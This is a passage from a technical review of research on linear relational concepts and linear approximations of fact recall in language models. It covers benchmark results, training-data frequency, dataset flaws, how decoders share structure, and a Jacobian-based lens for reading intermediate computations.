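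The comparisons of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, by Jørgensen and Hansen, and by Sadeghi and Becker do not include LRCs. The best independent test comes from *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), which used LRCs to study hierarchies such as the one from Osaka up to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They fitted a separate LRE for each level of a hierarchy in five domains: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. They also made the test harder by fitting on some branches and testing on others. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

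The measures and the two baselines were the same as in the original benchmark. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains:

| Method | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| SVM | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Input averaging | 0.39 | 0.16 |

LRCs scored highest in every domain on both measures. An SVM can't predict a label that isn't in its training data, so Sakata and colleagues let it train on part of the test data, which they regard as an advantage for the SVM. LRCs also scored highest on every test with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. On Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, input averaging was better than LRCs at editing locations and organisms with both prompt formats.

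These results make it much less likely that the original lead came only from the choice of one dataset or two older models. They don't show whether the baselines were strong enough, because Sakata and colleagues scaled their edits by the same formula and used the same uncentred averages.

When LREs fitted on one domain were used on another, such as an LRE for people applied to locations, classification accuracy often remained fairly high on Llama 3.1 8B. But edits succeeded far less often, and for some pairs of domains almost none worked.

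## What later studies say about the linear approximation

Every LRC is derived from an LRE, so a fault in the linear approximation can carry over to the concept direction. Several groups have since studied when the approximation works, what its matrices contain and whether averaging Jacobians finds them well. They tested LREs or similar maps, not LRCs, so their results are only indirect evidence about LRCs. The main independent evidence on LRCs themselves still comes from Sakata and colleagues, who used their own data and newer models instead of repeating the original benchmark.

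### Limits of the method itself

Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that each concept needs its own training example and that a correct guess can be mistaken for knowledge. They also assume that a subject has only one object per relation. A film can have two genres, but the classifier picks the genre with the highest dot product and misses the other. They say such cases would need a modified evaluation, which they did not try.

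A more basic problem is that some facts never reach the subject's activation. Chanin and colleagues cite evidence from Geva and colleagues that attention heads sometimes supply the fact themselves and write it directly to the end of the prompt. An LRC looks for the concept at the last subject token, so it would miss these facts. The method also can't handle concepts that don't fit the pattern of subject, relation and object, such as the tone of a paragraph. Results also vary with the choice of training examples, and Chanin and colleagues expect better choices to improve LRCs.

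### Which relations are linear

One explanation for the wide spread in LRE scores is how often the facts appeared in the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted LREs for 24 factual relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, whose training text is public. They counted how often each subject and its object occurred together in that text. A relation's average count correlated with its causality at 0.82. The correlation was lower for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

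Causality averaged above 0.9 once the count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, it made little difference when in training this happened. A relation whose facts were common enough was very likely to have a good LRE after 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens.

A model can recall rare facts that are not linear in this sense. A star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average in the training data. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits with the LRE succeeded only 44% of the time.

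Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, since testing that would mean training new models on altered text. The correlation between the two was only 0.42 for commonsense relations, though co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often text expresses such relations. The link may not hold for individual facts. When they used LRE scores to predict how often a particular subject and object occurred together, they did barely better than guessing the average.

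Merullo and colleagues also found that examples the model answers wrongly are as good for fitting an LRE as examples it answers correctly. This casts doubt on one reason the LRC method filters out wrong answers, namely that they add noise. But the filter also affects a later step that they did not test, which averages activations into a concept direction. If the model continues "Paris is located in the country of" with "Japan", the activation at the end of the prompt leads to Japan. Including it in the average would probably make the France direction less accurate, even if the same example is harmless for estimating W and b. One could test this by filtering the examples for each step separately.

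Rohweder and colleagues offer a different explanation, which concerns the subject more than the relation. They put each subject into a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and estimated which words the model was ready to produce about it:

mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Here s is the activation for France, the sᵢ are activations for other countries, and the Jᵢ are Jacobians at those countries under the same neutral prompt. Decoding this vector ranks the whole vocabulary. If "Paris" ranks high even though the prompt doesn't ask for a capital, the LRE for capitals should be faithful.

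Across 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject, such as people or countries, was left out. On six other models it was between 0.43 and 0.69, with GPT-J the lowest. The result depends a good deal on how the score is computed. On Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave 0.34, and adding a line break before the subject raised this to 0.66. Decoding the subject's activation directly, without any Jacobian, gave 0.79 on that model. The general idea that a relation is linear when its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation therefore seems more robust than this particular way of measuring it.

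In the same data, co-occurrence had a correlation of only 0.46 with faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the 0.82 correlation, which is with causality and comes from other models and a different set of relations. The two explanations could describe different stages of the same process, if frequent mentions of Paris alongside France make France prominent in the activation for Paris.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which measures linearity with maps fitted by regression, reports that models hallucinated more on the more linear relations in synthetic data. High linearity therefore does not guarantee that a model has learned the facts. GPT-J tends to name Clint Eastwood as the father of invented people with that surname, which may be an example, since a linear map returns an answer for any name.

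### Problems with the dataset

Some of the variation in LRE scores comes from the dataset. In 6 of its 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share their first token with another object. When asked where people had studied, OLMo-3-7B's top prediction was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so an LRE that always predicted "University" would have a faithfulness of 0.59. The LRE that Rohweder and colleagues fitted also scored 0.59.

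Two relations about years initially had perfect scores because the first token of each answer was just a space. Once Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. In their sample of 28 relations, leaving these two uncorrected would have lowered the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

LRCs average over all of an object's tokens, so objects that share a first token should be less of a problem for them. Ambiguous names are a more direct problem, because an LRC uses the last token of the name, which may carry facts about the wrong thing. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because the model associates the surname with a law firm known for whistleblowing work. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top words included "machining".

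### What the maps encode

An LRE for "capital city" may contain nothing specific to capitals. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's linear decoder to the subjects of every other relation. Three decoders for the gender a model associates with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were nearly interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation decoder even did better on characteristics than the decoder trained on them.

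Christ and colleagues extended the dataset to 79 relations to look for more such overlaps. Decoders that shared a property, such as "country of X", again worked on one another's subjects, while unrelated decoders scored zero. Some overlaps were superficial. For example, the decoder for the first letter of a word worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

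Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, not specific relations. This conclusion applies less clearly to LRCs because their decoders were trained on correct answers instead of computed from Jacobians, and because on the original 47 relations most decoders worked best on their own relation, with much less sharing between relations.

An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues fills part of this gap, because it uses Jacobian-based LREs. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Turkey, and swapped parts between the LREs for the two relations. In βWs + b, they kept the bias b of one relation and used the matrix W of the other. They did the same for two relations about athletes. The table shows how many answers were right for the relation that supplied b:

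| Relation that supplied b | Subjects | With its own W | With the other relation's W | With b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport played | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

So b mostly determines which relation the LRE computes, and W supplies information about the subject that related relations can share. W can't be shared freely, though. A W from the relation "official currency" gave only 6 correct capitals and 5 correct largest cities. Relations between forms of a word may work differently, since *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that maps with no bias term are highly effective for them.

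This suggests that the label "located in country: France" may be too specific for an LRC. Before scaling to unit length, an edit from England to France depends only on W† and the two average object activations, not on b. If W is similar for all country relations, the direction might be closer to "associated with France" than to "located in France". A French cheese or footballer could then get a high score, and changing Paris's country to Germany might also change the language the model gives for the city.

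This is an inference, and the most direct evidence on it is mixed. When Sakata and colleagues applied LREs from one domain to another, classification often still worked but edits mostly failed. A shared property would explain the classification result, but successful editing seems to need something more specific. A simple test would be to measure how well the France direction built from cities identifies French foods, companies and people.

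### Is the averaged Jacobian a good estimate?

Hernandez and colleagues took low faithfulness as a sign that the model decodes a relation non-linearly. Low faithfulness could also mean that a linear map exists but the averaged Jacobian estimates it poorly. A Jacobian gives the slope at the example subjects, which can differ greatly from the trend across them.

Suppose one coordinate x of the subject's activation is 1 for French cities and −1 for English ones, and the model computes the output y = tanh(5x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. The outputs are almost exactly 1 and −1, so a line through the two groups has a slope of about 1. But the curve is nearly flat at both points, with a slope of 5(1 − tanh²5), or about 0.0009. An LRE fitted to one city from each group would therefore predict about 0.0009 for a French city instead of 1.

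In one dimension, a larger β corrects this, and an LRC would be unaffected. With thousands of dimensions, the problem could be worse, because if the curve is flat along the direction that separates France from England, that direction has a tiny singular value and the low-rank inverse may discard it.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared LREs with a trained linear probe. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B whole sentences and asked about each sentence's language, tense, subjectivity or truthfulness. The probe received the activation for the sentence without the question and had to reproduce the probabilities the model gave each possible answer when asked. On Llama, the probe's F1 score for matching the model's top answers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.88 for subjectivity and 0.94 for truthfulness.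 The LRE came close only for truthfulness, where it scored slightly lower than the probe on Llama and slightly higher on Gemma.

The comparison favours the probe in several ways. The probe learned from thousands of sentences and the LRE from five, and the two methods used different prompts. Valer and colleagues also tried values of β only up to 5 for the LRE. Since 5 worked best for three of the four relations on Llama and for language on Gemma, a higher value might have worked better. For language on Gemma, the LRE was biased towards "Arabic" and "Swahili", which is the kind of error to expect when β is too small. LRCs don't depend on β, so they might avoid some of these failures.

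*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, tests how well a linear map predicts facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a map, with a bias term, from the subject's activation to the output vector of the answer's first token, and tested it on new subjects. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average over five models ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. On T-REx, a separate benchmark built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the right token came first 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

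They also propose a mechanism, which they studied in a one-layer transformer trained on random facts. Each subject's embedding came to hold the sum of vectors for all its attributes, and a small MLP learned to select the one matching the relation. When they replaced every fact and built new embeddings to match, the unchanged MLP still retrieved many of the new answers. They edited single facts in this model by inverting their linear maps. As with LRCs, a low-rank inverse worked better than a full one.

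Under this mechanism, the model can store an attribute linearly in the subject's activation and still use a non-linear step to select it, so low faithfulness alone doesn't show whether the storage or the selection is non-linear. A trained map that predicts well on new subjects shows that the storage is linear, but like any probe, it doesn't show that the model retrieves the fact in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues ran their causal tests on the small model, and their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

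A faithful LRE is stronger evidence about the model's own computation, especially if edits with its inverse also work. An unfaithful LRE is weak evidence for non-linear decoding, since too few examples, a flat slope or a poorly chosen β can also make an LRE unfaithful. The evidence for non-linear decoding would be stronger if a map trained on plenty of data also failed, or if that map predicted the answers well but edits along its directions had no effect.

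### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for intermediate steps that a model computes without writing them down. They found that the tuned lens, a linear map trained at each layer to match the model's output, tended to miss these steps and show the final answer instead. In place of a trained map, they use averaged Jacobians, without choosing a particular relation.

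The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the activation h at one layer affects the final-layer activations at the same token and all later ones. Averaging this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts of general text gives one matrix J per layer. To read an activation, the lens computes Jh and passes it through the model's decoder head, which ranks the whole vocabulary. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the later layers and then "seven". Its readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they showed the next word of the output.

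Each token also has its own direction, Jᵀu, where u is the vector the decoder head uses to score that token. To swap one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues write the part of h that lies in the plane of the two directions as c_old·v_old + c_new·v_new, and exchange the two coefficients. This is the same as

h → h + (c_old − c_new)(v_new − v_old)

An LRC edit also moves the activation along v_new − v_old, but by a fixed fraction of the activation's length, whereas the size of a swap depends on how strongly each concept is present. If the coefficients for soccer and rugby are 3 and 0.5, the swap moves the activation by 2.5 times the difference between the two directions. If the coefficients are equal, the swap changes nothing.

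In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the item's direction with that of another item in the category put the new item among the model's top five predictions in 88% of trials. Reaching the top five is easier than becoming the top prediction, but none of the new items had been in the top ten before the swap.

The directions differ from LRCs in several ways:

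| | LRC | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used for the matrix | 20 from one relation | 1,000 of general text |
| Where the activation comes from | Last subject token | Any token |
| Direction | W†(ō − b), scaled to length 1 | Jᵀu |
| Concepts covered | Objects with a training example | Every token in the vocabulary |

The lens uses the transpose where an LRC uses a pseudo-inverse, so its directions are suited to reading, though Gurnee and colleagues also use them for editing. The lens needs no labelled facts, but unlike LRCs, it can't represent a concept that takes several tokens in its basic form. It also has only one direction for "France", whether the text is about a city, a cheese or a footballer. Comparing that direction with the LRCs for "located in country: France" and for other French relations would show how much of an LRC is specific to its relation.
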